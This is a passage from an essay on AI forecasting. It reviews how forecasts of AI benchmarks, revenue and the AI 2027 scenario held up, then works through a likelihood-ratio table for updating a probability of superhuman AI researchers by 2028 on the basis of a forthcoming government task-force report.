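Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He thinks he went wrong partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. Guessing halfway is reasonable when the new trend has lasted only a few months. But if each new result is above the forecast and the forecaster keeps guessing halfway, her revisions become predictably upward. Todd corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

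Company leaders' predictions were more accurate than their reputation suggests. According to Todd, someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well. This supports trusting company statements, but AI progressed unusually fast in this period, and the same optimism would have looked much worse in a slower one.

Forecasters were too cautious about some things, but not everything. Todd and most others correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high. A forecaster who moved every AI forecast earlier in response to his findings would therefore be overcorrecting.

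The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027* against events. Todd, who considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, cites the project's August estimate that progress had been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR was right. The two results don't conflict, because the first compares many kinds of progress and the second only one.

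Qualitative predictions are harder to grade. Nobody can say that *AI 2027*'s missed prediction about China's AI projects came true at 80% of the expected speed. The scenario also attached no probability to the prediction, so we can't tell whether the miss was a serious error, as it would be if its writers had thought the prediction 90% likely, or quite ordinary, as it would be at 30%. The forecasts Todd describes are also mostly about benchmarks, revenue and adoption, so they provide little evidence of who is good at interpreting what governments do. To provide that evidence, forecasters have to record probabilities for policy events before they happen.

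### Recording ratios before the Force reports

Some people say in advance what would change their minds. When Anthropic suggested that its Mythos model had made staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that this was very unlikely, and that believing it would mean radically shorter timelines. Readers can hold the author to that if the evidence for the claim later improves. Giving a likelihood ratio for each possible outcome would make such a commitment more precise.

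The next good opportunity is the report of the Super Intelligence Force. If its 120 days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. A forecaster can prepare for it as follows:

1. Write down today's date and her current probabilities, assuming no deliberate slowdown.
2. List the possible outcomes so that exactly one will happen, including the outcome that no report appears.
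3. Estimate how likely each outcome is under each scenario. The figures for a scenario must add up to 100%.
4. Calculate the new probability for every outcome, and change the estimates if a result looks absurd.
5. Send the table to someone else, so that she can't quietly alter it later.
6. When the deadline passes, ask a person who hasn't seen the probabilities to decide which outcome occurred.
7. Enter the result. If the report contains something she didn't foresee, record that as a separate adjustment with a reason.

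Officials couldn't yet tell a fast takeoff from a slow one, so she can combine A and B into a single scenario, SAR by the end of 2028. Suppose she gives it a 60% probability.

| Outcome by 1 March 2027 | If SAR arrives by the end of 2028 | If it arrives later or never | Likelihood ratio | New probability of SAR by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a legal duty to report incidents, plus compulsory testing or limits on training | 15% | 8% | 1.9 | 74% |
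| Recommends a legal duty to report incidents and nothing stronger | 35% | 32% | 1.1 | 62% |
| Recommends only voluntary measures | 30% | 38% | 0.8 | 54% |
| No public report | 20% | 22% | 0.9 | 58% |

The deadline allows for a month's delay because government reports are often late. The four outcomes have overall chances of about 12%, 34%, 33% and 21%. Weighted by these chances, the new probabilities average 60%, as they must. She has also committed to lowering her forecast if the Force recommends only voluntary measures.

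She can use Augenblick and Rabin's measure to estimate how much the report should reduce her uncertainty. Her uncertainty at 60% is 0.24, and the expected squared change from this table is about 0.004, so the report should remove about 1.5% of her uncertainty on average. If she plans to spend a week reading commentary on it, she might do better to spend that time on METR's next assessment.

If the Force recommends strict rules and cites METR's November report as its reason, she has already counted most of that evidence, and a ratio of 1.9 would be too high. She can add a row for this case now, with a ratio nearer 1.2. If a newspaper leaks the recommendations in January, she should update then, and update again in February only if the final text differs from the leak.

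If a recommendation also makes a slowdown more likely, that effect belongs in her separate estimate of the chance of a slowdown.

After keeping such tables for a year or two, she can check whether outcomes she called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time, whether her forecasts moved more than her uncertainty fell, and whether her revisions kept going in the same direction. If her forecasts moved too much, she can use likelihood ratios closer to 1 in the future.
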